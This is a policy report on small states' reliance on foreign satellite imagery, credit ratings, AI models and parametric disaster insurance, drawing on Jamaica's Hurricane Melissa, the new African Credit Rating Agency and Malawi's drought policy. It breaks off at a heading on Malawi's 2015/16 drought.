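# Small states relying on foreign AI systems to understand their own crises

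## What a government needs to see in a crisis, and who supplies it

Small and poorer countries often learn how bad their own crises are from systems that foreign firms and agencies build and run, including credit ratings, weather forecasts, satellite images, cloud computing and, more recently, AI models. In ordinary times this reliance is mostly a procurement issue, but in a crisis a government may have a few days to act and no other way to find out what has happened.

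Jamaica relied on or was affected by nearly all of these systems within a month. Hurricane Melissa hit the west of the island on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 storm and did damage that the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) put at US$8.9 billion, nearly 40 per cent of GDP. The US National Hurricane Center in Miami forecast the storm's path. Three days before landfall, Jamaica's disaster office requested satellite images through the International Charter Space and Major Disasters, and a French institute managed the work, according to the Charter's *Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* (2025). The Finnish radar-satellite company ICEYE supplied the first national damage count through the American mapping firm Esri. About three weeks after the storm, the credit rating agency Fitch cut the country's outlook from positive to stable, which effectively ruled out an early upgrade, according to the Jamaica Observer's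 *Fitch revises Jamaica's outlook to stable, affirms 'BB-' rating* (2025). In 2026 the technology minister, Andrew Wheatley, warned in a directive published by Jamaica's Office of the Prime Minister that government bodies had already begun using AI, in some instances before any safeguards were in place. Wheatley named no products, but the market leaders are all foreign.

Jamaica ran some of the systems itself, though it relied on foreign ones most heavily where speed mattered most. The government has its own data centre and cloud platform, and had more than doubled their storage to 1,300 terabytes by March 2024 (Jamaica Observer, *$600-million eGov Data Centre upgrades completed*, 2024). According to Esri (2026), its emergency staff also put European satellite images and field reports from WhatsApp on one public dashboard.

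### Small states, crisis judgement and sovereignty

Most definitions of a small state are based on population. The Forum of Small States, a group at the United Nations, takes countries with under 10 million people. Singapore co-founded it in 1992 and it now has 108 members, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The World Bank's *Small States Update* gives a formal threshold of 1.5 million. Jamaica, with fewer than 3 million people, falls under the Forum's limit but exceeds the World Bank's.

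In this report, a small state is a country with too few people, experts or funds to build the systems it uses to judge its crises. Population alone is a poor measure of this. Singapore belongs to the UN's Forum of Small States, yet it has two national supercomputers and more than S$1 billion of public money behind its AI strategy, according to RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025). Malawi has over 20 million people but far less computing power and public funding for AI. A country can also be small by this definition for one system but not for another. Estonia can write and test much of its own software but will always rely on other countries for chips, according to TalTech's *AI at the gates* (2025), a collection of views from a technical university in Tallinn.

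The shortage is partly of money and talent but also, less obviously, of data. Jamaica can go decades without a major hurricane coming ashore, so even if it were rich, it would have few storms of its own on which to base a model of hurricane damage.

A crisis judgement is a government's own conclusion about what is happening, how bad it is and what to do, reached in time to act. Acting in time can mean relying on incomplete data. ICEYE (2025) reported that its early assessment covered about 428,000 buildings and found about 116,000 of them damaged, and that Jamaica's prime minister used the company's data to prepare a presentation to parliament. After more imaging, the totals were 960,000 buildings and roughly 191,000 damaged. The share of damaged buildings fell from 27 per cent to 20, presumably because the satellites had covered the worst-hit places first. A minister who had applied the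 early rate to the whole island would have expected some 260,000 damaged buildings, about a third too many. Even so, that estimate would have been a far better basis for sending out tarpaulins than an exact figure in January.

Legal sovereignty is the authority to decide, and no foreign firm took any of that from Jamaica's cabinet. But a government also needs to know enough to decide, and it can lose that ability while its legal authority stays whole. In *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, Mohamed Shareef draws on experience as a minister responsible for technology in the Maldives to make the same distinction between the legal right to govern, which the state keeps, and the material capacity to govern, which it loses. Shareef adds that data protection authorities in small island states have one to five technical staff, which suggests how few people could check a foreign vendor's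 work. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, ask which particular capabilities a state controls, at which layer of the technology, and at what cost, rather than treating sovereignty as one condition that a state has or lacks. Their question is more useful to a finance or disaster ministry, and answering it requires knowing what the layers are.

### How a foreign system arrives at a judgement

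The damage count begins with observations. A radar satellite sends microwave pulses to the ground and records the echoes, so it can work at night and through cloud. ICEYE had images of flooded areas by 24 October, four days before landfall. The supplier chooses where the satellite points, how often it returns and who receives the pictures. A rating agency instead starts with budget and debt figures, many of them from the government it is rating. A language model is trained on an enormous quantity of text, very little of it about any one small country.

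Next, a model turns the observations into an estimate. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and fitting it means changing them until the outputs match past cases where people already know the answer. For storm damage, these might be before-and-after images from earlier hurricanes, labeled to show which buildings lost their roofs. The supplier picks the past cases. If most of them came from Florida, the model may misclassify a sheet-metal roof in Black River, and nobody in Kingston could easily tell.

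The next choices concern how the model should answer, and they are more than technical details. Suppose that 150,000 of Jamaica's 960,000 buildings were damaged. (The figures here are invented for illustration.) At a sensitive setting, the model might catch 90 per cent of the damaged buildings and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the intact ones, giving a count of about 175,000. At a strict setting, it might catch 75 per cent and wrongly flag 1 per cent, giving a count of about 121,000 from the same images of the same storm. The sensitive setting suits a relief agency, which would rather visit an intact house than miss a ruined one, and the strict setting suits somebody who has to pay per damaged building. The comparable step in a language model is tuning, further training by which a developer shapes how the model answers, including what it refuses, how much it hedges and whose version of a disputed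 event it presents as neutral.

Someone then has to run the trained model to get answers, which is called inference. This needs computers that the supplier usually owns. That hardly matters for small models, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, Jamaica's government data centre could store more than 400 copies, but running a single copy would take specialised processors with nearly three terabytes of fast memory between them. Whoever owns the computers also decides which customers wait when demand is high, and which country's law covers the questions that users type in.

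The last consideration is the terms of access, which include the price, the licence, the permitted uses, and what the supplier's government allows. ICEYE gave its Jamaican data to government agencies and charities for free through a disaster programme that Esri runs, so Jamaica would have had no contract to enforce if the data had come late or stopped.

The government still supplies local knowledge and makes the final decision. Rain Ottis, a professor at TalTech, argues that a human must make that decision and that any AI system for crisis response needs rigorous testing in exercises beforehand. Testing is the more demanding requirement. Having an official approve a damage figure doesn't protect anyone if the official has no way to tell whether it might be wrong.

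### Four ways dependence can go wrong

Withdrawal is the loss of a system because its supplier, or the supplier's government, cuts it off. It can be total or partial, and its one advantage is that everyone notices it. The motive may have nothing to do with the country that loses access.

Misjudgement happens when a working system gives a wrong answer because its data or assumptions do not fit the country. It need not be deliberate, and it can go on for years because a bad estimate of an unfamiliar quantity looks much like a good one. Field checks can catch misjudgements about buildings, but it is much harder to check a probability of default or an AI assistant's summary of a border dispute.

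A system's tilt towards its supplier's interests looks like misjudgement from outside, except that the errors lean one way. The damage count shows how a tilt could enter without any false statement, since an insurer that also ran the model would have a reason to prefer the strict setting. But an incentive is weak evidence of a tilt. Showing one requires comparing the system's errors across cases where the supplier's interests differ, and few governments have enough cases.

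Using foreign AI also exposes a government's own information, since a ministry that asks a foreign assistant to redraft a cabinet paper sends that paper abroad. "A lot of Jamaica's data is going overseas," Anu El told the Jamaica Gleaner in *New AI platform launches as Ja prepares public debate on AI rules* (2026). El has an interest in saying this, having founded OpenJM, a Jamaican platform that competes with the foreign ones, but Wheatley's directive also asked for rules on privacy and data sovereignty. A government in a debt crisis has more to lose than most, because others could profit from knowing its negotiating position.

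These failures need separate treatment because a remedy for one can worsen another. A national system removes most of the risk of withdrawal and exposure, but if the local data are thin, it may misjudge more than the foreign system did. OpenJM cost about US$2.5 million and modifies publicly available AI technology, but El acknowledges that it still lacks good Jamaican data: "Whatever Google finds is what OpenJM will find." A second foreign supplier protects well against withdrawal, but does little to prevent misjudgement if both suppliers' systems were trained on the same past cases.

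### Chokepoints and substitutes

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out the best-known theory of this kind of dependence, which starts from how networks grow. New members tend to connect to the points that already have the most connections, services become more valuable as more people use them, and central firms learn more than others do. Trade, finance and communications therefore come to run through a few hubs, most of them in rich countries and above all in the United States. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but they also give the governments with legal authority over them leverage over other countries.

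A state with jurisdiction over a network hub can use it in two ways. It can collect information from what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect), and it can limit, penalise or cut off others' use of the hub (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence more broadly, centred on the bargaining advantage an actor gains from its position in a network.

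People often forget that Farrell and Newman's theory requires a state to have suitable domestic institutions as well as a hub. They judged that the United States and its allies could both watch and cut off users of SWIFT, the system banks use to send payment messages. On the internet, they thought Washington could watch but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off. Whether a state meets this condition can change quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski think the theory now fits frontier AI, with a handful of products and their cloud infrastructure as the hub. Their main evidence is the US export order of June 2026 that led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

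The theory explains only some of the risks to small states. Withdrawal corresponds roughly to the chokepoint effect and exposure to the panopticon effect, but misjudgement can happen without coercion. The theory also concentrates on adversaries, whereas a small state is at least as likely to lose a service because of a quarrel or budget cut in which it plays no part.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye held that global networks have several possible hubs, that dependence tends to run both ways, and that lopsided networks even out as others fill the gaps. Farrell and Newman set out to rebut this older, more hopeful view, but satellite navigation gives it some support. Washington's ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis helped push Europe, Russia and China to build or revive their own systems, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Small states can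 now choose among four systems and paid almost none of the cost, but they could not have brought this about themselves. Mutual dependence reassures countries whose business matters to their suppliers, but Shareef describes a small state's contract as a rounding error to a global supplier.

Tera Allas, a British economist, makes a more practical objection in *AI and sovereignty* (2026). She thinks that talk of sovereignty underrates how many substitutes exist, and cites a McKinsey finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of concentrated trade. A buyer can turn to a near equivalent, as food makers already do when they use synthetic vanillin in place of vanilla from Madagascar. It can also reach the same output by another production method, go back to older technology such as a paper street atlas, or rebuild the thing at home, slowly and expensively. Control then becomes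 a kind of insurance, and a government has to decide where it is worth paying for. Allas's example is Britain's F-35 fighters, which have no off switch but would degrade over time if Washington stopped providing software updates and spare parts.

In the simplest calculation, control is worth buying if its yearly cost is less than the yearly chance of losing the foreign system multiplied by the extra loss the country would then suffer. If the chance is 2 per cent and the extra loss is US$50 million, control is worth up to US$1 million a year, plus something for the skills the country gains. That would pay for a standing agreement with a second image supplier, and perhaps some training for the people who check the first supplier's images, but not for a satellite programme.

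I think this is the right way to frame the problem, and the Jamaican case partly supports it. Besides ICEYE's pictures, Jamaica had maps from NASA, including one of damage to vegetation, and the Charter request brought in UN and European analysts. But substitutes have to arrive in time. Allas's alternatives mostly involve higher costs or lower quality over months and years, whereas a disaster office needs its answer within the week. Substitutes also have to come from another country, because a second American supplier would help if the first went bankrupt but not if Washington ordered both to cut off service.

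### Why governments buy abroad anyway

Small states are usually right to accept this arrangement readily. UN-SPIDER's *Hurricane Melissa Nears Jamaica as Caribbean Braces for Widespread Damage* (2025), from the United Nations office that helps countries use space data in disasters, states that only satellites can monitor hurricanes of that size effectively, and Jamaica has no satellites. Alicia Edwards, who heads the country's spatial data branch, said of the ICEYE count that "this was our first national rapid assessment". The quotation comes from ICEYE's own publicity and flatters the company, but her claim is simply that Jamaica had never before sent such data to its international partners within a week of a hurricane.

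Small states often have to choose between a foreign system and none. Shareef describes a minister choosing between a foreign company's proprietary cyclone model and no early warning, a case in which survival outweighs transparency. Local alternatives, where they are possible, tend to be worse. The gap may be widening, since Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training leading models grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year. A government that insisted on its own system for every crisis would have less money for other protections, such as shelters.

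The argument for relying on foreign suppliers is strongest for storm tracking and satellite imagery, where they can observe more than a small state can. It is weaker for public debt. Jamaica's finance ministry knows its own budget better than Fitch does and could already write a competent assessment of its own creditworthiness, but lenders would want one from somebody else.

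## Credit ratings and the new African rating agency

A sovereign credit rating is a firm's judgement of how able and willing a government is to repay its debts on time and in full. Lenders want an outside opinion because a government that needs money has good reason to overrate itself. Three firms, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, rate about 95 per cent of the world's debt, according to Megatrends Afrika's *Judging One's Own Credit* (2026). African leaders have long accused these firms of judging the continent too harshly, and in October 2026 the African Union (AU) launched a new agency in Mauritius. Researchers have found errors in ratings, but the errors are smaller than the accusation implies, and not all of them disadvantage African countries.

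### How agencies make a rating

Dähler (2020), in *Bias or ignorance?*, compared the documents of nine rating agencies and found that their procedures are much alike. The process starts when a government asks for a rating, or when an agency decides on its own that investors want one. Analysts gather data, send questions to the finance ministry and meet its officials. They assess the country's income and growth, access to foreign currency, budget and debt, central bank's record on inflation, political stability and history of repayment. S&P combines its scores for these factors into an "indicative rating level", which the analysts use to draft a proposal. A committee discusses the proposal, votes, and tells the government the result before publishing it. Fuchs and Gehring, in *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings*, point out that the committee can depart from the proposal at its discretion.

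The result is a letter grade, from AAA down to D for a borrower in default. Researchers usually number the grades from 21 to 1, and each step is a notch. The most important dividing line is between BBB- (12), the lowest investment grade, and BB+ (11), the highest speculative, or "junk", grade. Jamaica's BB- is three notches below investment grade.

A credit rating combines a model with expert judgement. If a country's indicators point to BB, the analysts might propose BB- because much of its dollar debt falls due within two years, and the committee might restore the BB because it trusts the new finance minister. The model still largely determines the rating. Dähler describes an early study in which eight public indicators, including income per head, inflation and past defaults, reproduced the agencies' ratings with a typical error of about 1.2 notches. Judgement settles the last notch or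 so, which matters little at AA but a great deal at BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating.

This judgement is hard to check. A rating ranks borrowers by risk without giving a probability of default, so one country's default or clean record cannot show that its rating was wrong. Researchers have to compare many countries over many years. A second opinion from another big agency adds little, because Fitch's and S&P's ratings had a correlation of 0.987 in Fuchs and Gehring's data.

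### How a downgrade feeds a crisis

A downgrade raises the interest a government pays on its next bond, but not on most bonds it has already sold, since these usually pay a fixed rate. For example, a hypothetical government with revenue of US$5 billion a year plans to replace a maturing US$1 billion bond with a new ten-year bond at 7 per cent. After a cut from BBB- to BB+, investors ask for 8.5 per cent. The government pays an extra US$150 million over the bond's life, which is US$15 million a year, or only 0.3 per cent of annual revenue.

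A downgrade below investment grade can turn this into a crisis. Many pension funds' rules forbid them to hold junk bonds, and regulators make other institutions set aside costly extra capital against them. If such investors normally buy two-fifths of the country's bonds and nobody replaces them, the government raises only US$600 million. It must find the other US$400 million, 8 per cent of its revenue, within the year from taxes, reserves or spending cuts. Funds that already hold its bonds may have to sell them. The government's rating also acts as an informal ceiling on the ratings of its banks and companies, so their borrowing costs rise too. The economy slows, which weakens the country's position at its next ratings review.

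In 2023 only two of the 32 rated African countries, Botswana and Mauritius, had investment-grade ratings, according to the United Nations Development Programme's brief *Lowering the Cost of Borrowing in Africa* (2023). The rest could still be downgraded further. Chatham House's *Why an African Credit Rating Agency isn't a good idea* (2025) observes that a one-notch cut brings a single-B country much nearer to default grade than it does an AAA country.

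Chatham House, a London think tank, also argues that agencies tend to follow the market. Investors' appetite for risk changes with American monetary conditions, which no agency can predict, and when it falls, the weakest borrowers lose their lenders first. On this account, agencies often downgrade countries after investors have already left. A downgrade still has some effect of its own, because the rules on what funds may hold refer to ratings rather than market prices.

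Fear of a downgrade can also affect what a government does in a crisis. In 2020 the G20 group of large economies offered poor countries a pause in their debt payments so that they could spend more on the pandemic. The African Peer Review Mechanism's *An Africa Credit Rating Agency (AfCRA)* states that agencies downgraded Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia and Senegal for taking part, and that other governments stayed out for fear of the same. The Mechanism, the AU body that reviews how member states govern, is an interested party, since it designed the new agency. But even without a threat from an agency, finance ministers faced a real choice between debt relief now and market access later.

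### Whether agencies favour their own countries

Fuchs and Gehring's 2017 study is the most careful test of national bias in ratings. They collected monthly ratings of 143 sovereigns from January 1990 to June 2013, issued by nine agencies in the United States, Japan, China, Germany, Canada and Cyprus. They first estimated how ratings depended on economic and political facts such as income, debt, past defaults and the rule of law, which explained 86 per cent of the variation. They then added, one at a time, features of the relationship between the agency's home country and the country it was rating. Their strictest version compared only the ratings that different agencies gave the same country in the same period, so anything peculiar to that country, such as the dollar's role as a reserve currency, could not explain the differences.

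Agencies rated their home country 0.95 points higher on the 21-point scale than they rated other countries with the same characteristics. After September 2008, during the global financial crisis, the gap grew to 1.7 points. In the crisis period, countries whose languages were further from that of the agency's home country also tended to get lower ratings. For an agency from an English-speaking country, the difference between a Dutch-speaking and a Chinese-speaking country was about half a point. Once Fuchs and Gehring accounted for language, the home country's advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that much of it came from familiarity. They found no sign that the agencies had better information about familiar countries, and think it more likely that analysts trusted those countries more. Measures of ethnic and racial distance had no effect.

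Financial interests played a smaller part. Agencies gave better ratings to countries where banks from the agency's home country had more exposure, but a country had to account for an extra 22 per cent of those banks' foreign exposure to gain one point, so few small states could benefit much. For comparison, Ireland accounted for 5.5 per cent of German banks' exposure in January 2009.

The authors concluded that the evidence for a political effect was "at best weak". Countries that voted with the agency's home country at the United Nations did not get significantly better ratings over the whole period, though they did after September 2008. American military aid was associated with higher ratings from American agencies in some tests, but this result did not hold when each agency was tested separately.

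Dähler disputes this and argues that agencies do favour their home country's allies. In Dähler's examples, American agencies rated Israel on average 2.33 notches higher than the Chinese agency Dagong did, while Dagong rated the United States just two notches above junk. Dähler thinks that Fuchs and Gehring missed the effect because they left out unreported loans from China and swap lines, under which one central bank lends another its currency. Dähler promises in the abstract to show the bias, but could not get the rating data because of pandemic library closures, and the paper contains no results. The hypothesis is worth testing, but the Israeli example alone could not establish it, since a gap between two agencies does not show which of them is wrong or why.

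The study found that rating agencies give higher ratings to their home countries and to countries that feel familiar to them. None of this measures a penalty on Africa. A small state gets no home bonus because it has no agency, and governments that consult language models built abroad may face a similar disadvantage. Linguistic distance lowers a country's rating by perhaps half a notch, well within the 1.2-notch error of the simple indicators. The finding also weakens the case for the proposed remedy, because an agency based in Port Louis should be expected to overrate Mauritius.

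### What the US$75 billion estimate measures

The best-known figure in the African debate comes from the UNDP brief, which compares the three agencies' ratings with scores from Trading Economics, a data firm whose algorithm relies mostly on macroeconomic figures. The ratings and scores often disagreed, but the brief calls the differences "non-systematic". One agency might underrate a country that another overrated, and countries in similar positions received quite different ratings. UNDP attributed this to thin data and to how much subjective judgement each agency applied, not necessarily to bias.

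The study then estimated what the differences cost. It calculated the lower yield (the return that investors demand) that each country's bonds would have had if ratings had matched the algorithm more closely. The total was US$74.5 billion, made up of interest that governments would have saved and extra money that they could have raised. The table gives both in billions of US dollars. Eurobonds are bonds in a foreign currency, usually dollars.

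| Bonds | Interest saved over the bonds' life | Extra borrowing | Interest saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local currency, 13 countries | 14.2 | 30.9 | 2.2 |
| Eurobonds, 16 countries | 13.8 | 15.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | 28.1 | 46.4 | 3.1 |

The US$74.5 billion is therefore not an annual cost, although people often quote it as one. *Africa launches credit rating agency to address financing challenges* (2026), from the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA), reports that UNECA's deputy head, Hanan Morsy, said risk premiums cost Africa about US$75 billion a year in excess interest. If that number comes from the UNDP brief, it is about 24 times too high. It would also be hard to reconcile with the AU's figure for the continent's entire external debt service in 2024, which Xinhua's *AU-mandated Africa Credit Rating Agency officially launched in Mauritius* (2026) gives as US$163 billion, including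 principal. UNDP may have encouraged the confusion by comparing its total with annual figures for aid and infrastructure needs.

More than three-fifths of the total is money that governments could have borrowed and would have had to repay, so it is not a cost in the ordinary sense. Egypt and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, account for nearly 60 per cent of the total. A smaller borrower such as Rwanda would save about US$11 million a year in interest on Eurobonds.

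The tables also seem inconsistent with UNDP's own finding. If the errors scattered in both directions, correcting them should have raised some countries' borrowing costs, yet every country in both tables gains. Either the agencies' errors tend to count against African countries after all, or the estimate mainly includes errors whose correction would help. Chatham House raises the more basic objection that the brief admitted its comparison scores were not necessarily the most accurate measure of default risk, which is what a rating is supposed to measure. A gap between a country's rating and its score may therefore show only that the algorithm omits relevant factors, such as the quality of the country's institutions.

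A better test is whether African governments default less often than others with the same rating, as they should if the agencies are too harsh on them. Chatham House cites research by Moody's that found very similar default rates. But Moody's was in effect assessing its own ratings, and sovereign defaults are so rare that small differences would not show. An unfairly low rating may also look accurate afterwards if it drives away a country's lenders and so pushes it towards default. Still, the test gives the agencies a fair amount of support. A 2024 Reuters investigation also found no systemic bias in their African ratings, according to allAfrica's *African Union to Launch Continent's First Credit Rating Agency in Mauritius* (2026).

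### How much a better rating could change

African governments pay more to borrow than other governments with the same ratings. A commonly quoted estimate of the difference is about 2.9 percentage points, or US$29 million a year on a US$1 billion bond. UNDP's correction lowers the yield on a typical country's Eurobonds by about 0.7 points, which would save US$7 million a year on the same bond.

A better rating cannot remove the larger amount, because the comparison already holds ratings equal. The comparison implies that bond investors judge African governments more harshly than the agencies do, and so that the campaign for fairer ratings is aimed at the more lenient of the two. Chatham House reports that a 2023 paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also found a premium for sub-Saharan borrowers, but that it disappeared once the analysis allowed for opaque budgets, unreliable regulation,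 large untaxed informal economies and weak financial sectors. That result may understate investors' prejudice a little, since some common measures of governance rest on the impressions of outside experts, who could share it. But lenders are right to charge more for budget secrecy, at least.

After Senegal's government changed in 2024, about US$11 billion of undisclosed public liabilities came to light, equal to a third of GDP according to Chatham House. Until then, outsiders who relied on the official figures had thought the country's finances were much healthier than they were. A 2023 UNDP calculation implied that ratings based more closely on economic fundamentals would have saved Senegal US$897 million in interest on its Eurobonds and let it raise another US$1.06 billion. If much of the missing debt already existed by then, the figures for those fundamentals were partly wrong. Dähler had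 assumed that rating agencies knew about unreported Chinese loans, because governments that want credit have a reason to be open with them. Senegal's case suggests that this assumption is optimistic.

Senegal's hidden debt also complicates the case for an African rating agency. In 2022 Macky Sall, then Senegal's president and the AU's chair, called for a pan-African agency, arguing that international ratings were unjust to African countries. His presidency ended with the 2024 change of government. The hidden debt does not establish who knew what, but it shows why lenders will not take a finance ministry's word and why an agency close to governments would face suspicion. Senegal needed outside raters, but they were not enough, since the debt came out only when new people gained access to the books. A requirement to publish audited debt figures would probably have done more than a third or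 fourth rating.

### Launching the Africa Credit Rating Agency

The AU's interest in ratings began in January 2017, when it gave the Peer Review Mechanism a mandate to help member states deal with rating agencies. Finance ministers declared in March 2019 that Africa needed its own agency, and in July 2023 they endorsed a self-funding one led by the private sector. The start date slipped repeatedly. Officials first aimed for 2024, and TRT Afrika reported a plan to open on 31 December with annual operating capital of US$873,000. The target then moved to June and later September 2025, according to allAfrica's *African Credit Rating Agency to Launch September 2025*. Mauritius won the contest to host the agency that September. In May 2026 the AU Commission's chair expected a June launch, according to ENA's *Africa Moves to Create Credit Rating Agency to Counter Global Rating Bias*. The Africa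 Credit Rating Agency, or AfCRA, held its launch ceremony on 7 October 2026.

The budget in that plan would pay for a small team, whereas Dähler counted about 12,000 employees at Moody's. But a small agency can still rate governments. Capital Intelligence, one of the nine agencies in Fuchs and Gehring's study, does so from its base in Cyprus with fewer than 20 staff, and it is officially registered in the European Union.

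The Peer Review Mechanism's earlier plan allowed African governments to hold shares in the agency, directly or through public institutions. By the launch, according to Xinhua, governments could not own any, a rule meant to protect the agency from political influence. The agency is supposed to earn its income from the borrowers it rates, the "issuer-pays" model that the big three also use. This model gives every agency a reason to please its customers, which may be awkward for a new agency with few of them. The African Union also still has a role. In a set of questions and answers, it gave the Peer Review Mechanism the job of ensuring that AfCRA "aligns with broader African Union objectives". An investor might reasonably ask what would happen if an honest rating conflicted with those objectives.

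Sifiso Falala, a South African, is AfCRA's interim chief executive. Falala founded Sovereign Africa Ratings, which has already rated Ghana, Uganda and South Africa (allAfrica, *African Union Names Sifiso Falala Interim CEO of Credit Rating Agency*, 2026). AfCRA had yet to start rating when *Investors will have the final say on Africa's new credit rating agency* (Orucho, 2026) described its work on 5 November as still to come.

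### Whether investors will trust it

Chatham House objects that African governments compete for investment with borrowers all over the world, so international investors need ratings that compare Ghana with Guatemala as well as with Kenya. An Africa-only view would not help them, and they would expect it to be optimistic and discount it. Critics would accuse Africa of "grading its own homework". Chatham House would rather see governments publish better data and set up offices to deal with investors, as Egypt has.

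Supporters have given two replies. One is that African analysts would know things that outsiders miss. The Institute for Security Studies' *Can an African Credit Rating Agency overcome investor scepticism?* quotes Hannah Wanjie Ryder, head of the consultancy Development Reimagined, as saying that they would better understand the informal sector, for instance, and would credit governments for how hard they work to avoid default. The other reply comes from Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, who insists that Africa wants fair ratings, not favourable ones. This second reply answers Chatham House directly, but only a record of accurate ratings could prove it right.

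The other reply concedes most of the point. Misheck Mutize, the Peer Review Mechanism's ratings specialist, argues in allAfrica's *Africa's New Credit Agency* (2026) that AfCRA should not compete directly with the big three. Mutize writes that Africa's pension funds, banks and insurers have about US$4 trillion and keep most of it in short-term government debt, partly because they know so little about other borrowers. Africa had fewer than 4,000 credit ratings at the end of 2025, against 823,000 in the European Union. More ratings could help local savings fund local roads and factories. Chatham House agrees that an African agency "may well have value" for borrowers in local currencies. But the Mechanism's earlier document named lower premiums on foreign-currency bonds as a prime indicator of success. UNECA reported that Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, who chairs the AU Commission, has since cautioned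 that AfCRA alone will not much reduce the cost of capital, and the evidence on premiums supports him.

AfCRA also needs recognition by regulators to affect foreign borrowing. Banks in the United States and the European Union can use only officially recognised agencies' ratings when they work out how much capital to hold, and many funds' rules refer to the big three by name or in effect. American regulators turned Dagong down in 2010. Japan's JCR and Canada's DBRS took many years to gain international acceptance, according to Megatrends Afrika. It also asks what would happen if S&P rated a country BB- and AfCRA rated it BBB. The higher rating would probably make very little difference at first, because a fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds would still have to go by S&P.

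A foreign agency may also buy a local one. The Bretton Woods Project's *From risk perception to financial power* (2026) reports that the big three eventually absorbed most of India's domestic agencies. Moody's has bought Global Credit Ratings, the largest agency with headquarters in Africa. Barring governments from owning AfCRA protects its judgement, but may also make it easier for a foreign agency to buy.

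Governments seem to complain more often about getting a credit rating than about losing one, which is unusual among foreign systems, because an agency can go on rating a country that never asked. Access can still depend on outsiders, however. South Africa was the only African country with a sovereign rating in 1994, and from 2003 UNDP paid S&P to rate others. In November 2026 Moody's withdrew its South African subsidiary from the country's regulated ratings system, which left the lender African Bank with only S&P, according to PressPortal's *African Bank ends Moody's ratings relationship, retains S&P Global as sole agency* (2026). A company can manage with one agency, but 23 African economies have no rating from any of the big three, and AfCRA could be the first agency to rate them. These economies probably include the countries with the least data and the least money to pay for a rating.

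The dispute over Afreximbank, a pan-African trade bank, was an early sign of how hard independence will be for AfCRA. When Fitch downgraded the bank, the Peer Review Mechanism took the bank's side. Afreximbank's defenders wanted it to get the same privileged treatment as the World Bank when governments cannot pay all their creditors. The World Economic Forum's *Can the African Union change global credit practices* (2025) notes that private investors own about 40 per cent of Afreximbank, whereas governments own all of the World Bank. The Mechanism had also named Afreximbank among the institutions whose support could bring AfCRA business. Investors will learn more about AfCRA's independence from its first downgrade of an AU member, or of a bank that backs it, than from its founding documents.

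## Disaster insurance that pays when a model says so: Malawi and Jamaica

Parametric insurance pays when a measured or modelled quantity, such as a storm's air pressure or an estimate of lost crops, crosses a level fixed in the contract, whatever the actual damage. It affects a government's budget directly, unlike a credit rating, which lenders are free to ignore. In 2016 about 6.5 million Malawians needed food, but Malawi's drought policy at first paid nothing because the insurer's model estimated that 20,594 people were affected. Jamaica received nothing from a US$150 million policy after Hurricane Beryl in 2024 and the full amount after Hurricane Melissa in 2025. Malawi's model was wrong, whereas Jamaica's trigger worked after Beryl more or less as the government had agreed when it bought the policy.

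### Why governments buy it

Under an ordinary policy, the insurer sends people to survey the damage and pays for what they find, which can take months after a national disaster. After Hurricane Ivan caused losses of over US$6 billion across the Caribbean in 2004, the region's leaders asked the World Bank to help them design something better. This led to the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF), a pool that began in 2007 and now also covers Central American countries. CCRIF (2024) explains that it chose parametric cover largely because it is cheaper, since it requires no loss survey, and because it can settle claims within 14 days. CCRIF (2015) also pointed out that the payout doesn't depend on what a country does after buying the policy, so a government that strengthens its roofs still receives the same payout.

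The disadvantage is basis risk, the chance that a policy pays nothing after a real disaster, or pays without one. Malawi had already faced this in an earlier four-year scheme backed by the World Bank and British aid. The government bought contracts that would pay if a national average drought index crossed a threshold. Whenever one part of the country was dry, another part had enough rain to keep the average from crossing it, so the contracts never paid.

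### How Africa RiskView counts the hungry

The African Union set up African Risk Capacity (ARC) in 2012 to help its member states prepare for extreme weather, according to Oxford Policy Management's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (2025). ARC's insurance arm, ARC Ltd, is a mutual company, according to e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of ARC*. Its members are the governments that buy its policies, along with Britain and Germany, which supplied capital.

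ARC's drought payouts depend on a program called Africa RiskView. It compares satellite estimates of rainfall, in ten-day steps, with the water a reference crop needs between planting and harvest. Where the crop's water shortfall is larger than normal for the area, the program uses data on poverty and livelihoods to estimate how many people are affected, then converts that number into the cost of helping them. Each government customises the program with ARC, including by choosing the reference crop.

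*The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, gives the terms of Malawi's policy for the 2015/16 season. The premium was US$4.7 million. The policy would pay if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were affected, which corresponded to a response cost of US$58.58 million. Malawi would then receive about 27 per cent of the cost above that amount, up to US$30 million.

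The program's result can depend on which variety of maize it assumes, as a simplified example shows. The weather is invented, but the policy terms are Malawi's. Suppose that maize needs 100 millimetres of water in each month of growth, and that 100, 40, 70 and 100 millimetres of rain fall in the four months after planting. A four-month variety gets 310 of the 400 millimetres it needs, or 78 per cent. Farmers harvest a three-month variety before the fourth month's rain, so it gets 210 of 300, or 70 per cent. If the program counts a crop as failed below 75 per cent, it registers no drought for four-month maize and a severe one for three-month maize.

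Suppose that 5 million people in the area live off maize and two-fifths of them could not afford to replace a lost harvest. With the same rainfall data, the number affected is zero under the four-month setting, so the policy pays nothing, and 2 million under the three-month setting. The policy's terms imply a cost of about US$42 per person, so the modelled response cost for 2 million people is US$84 million. This is roughly US$26 million above the payout threshold, and Malawi gets about US$7 million.

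### Malawi's drought of 2015/16

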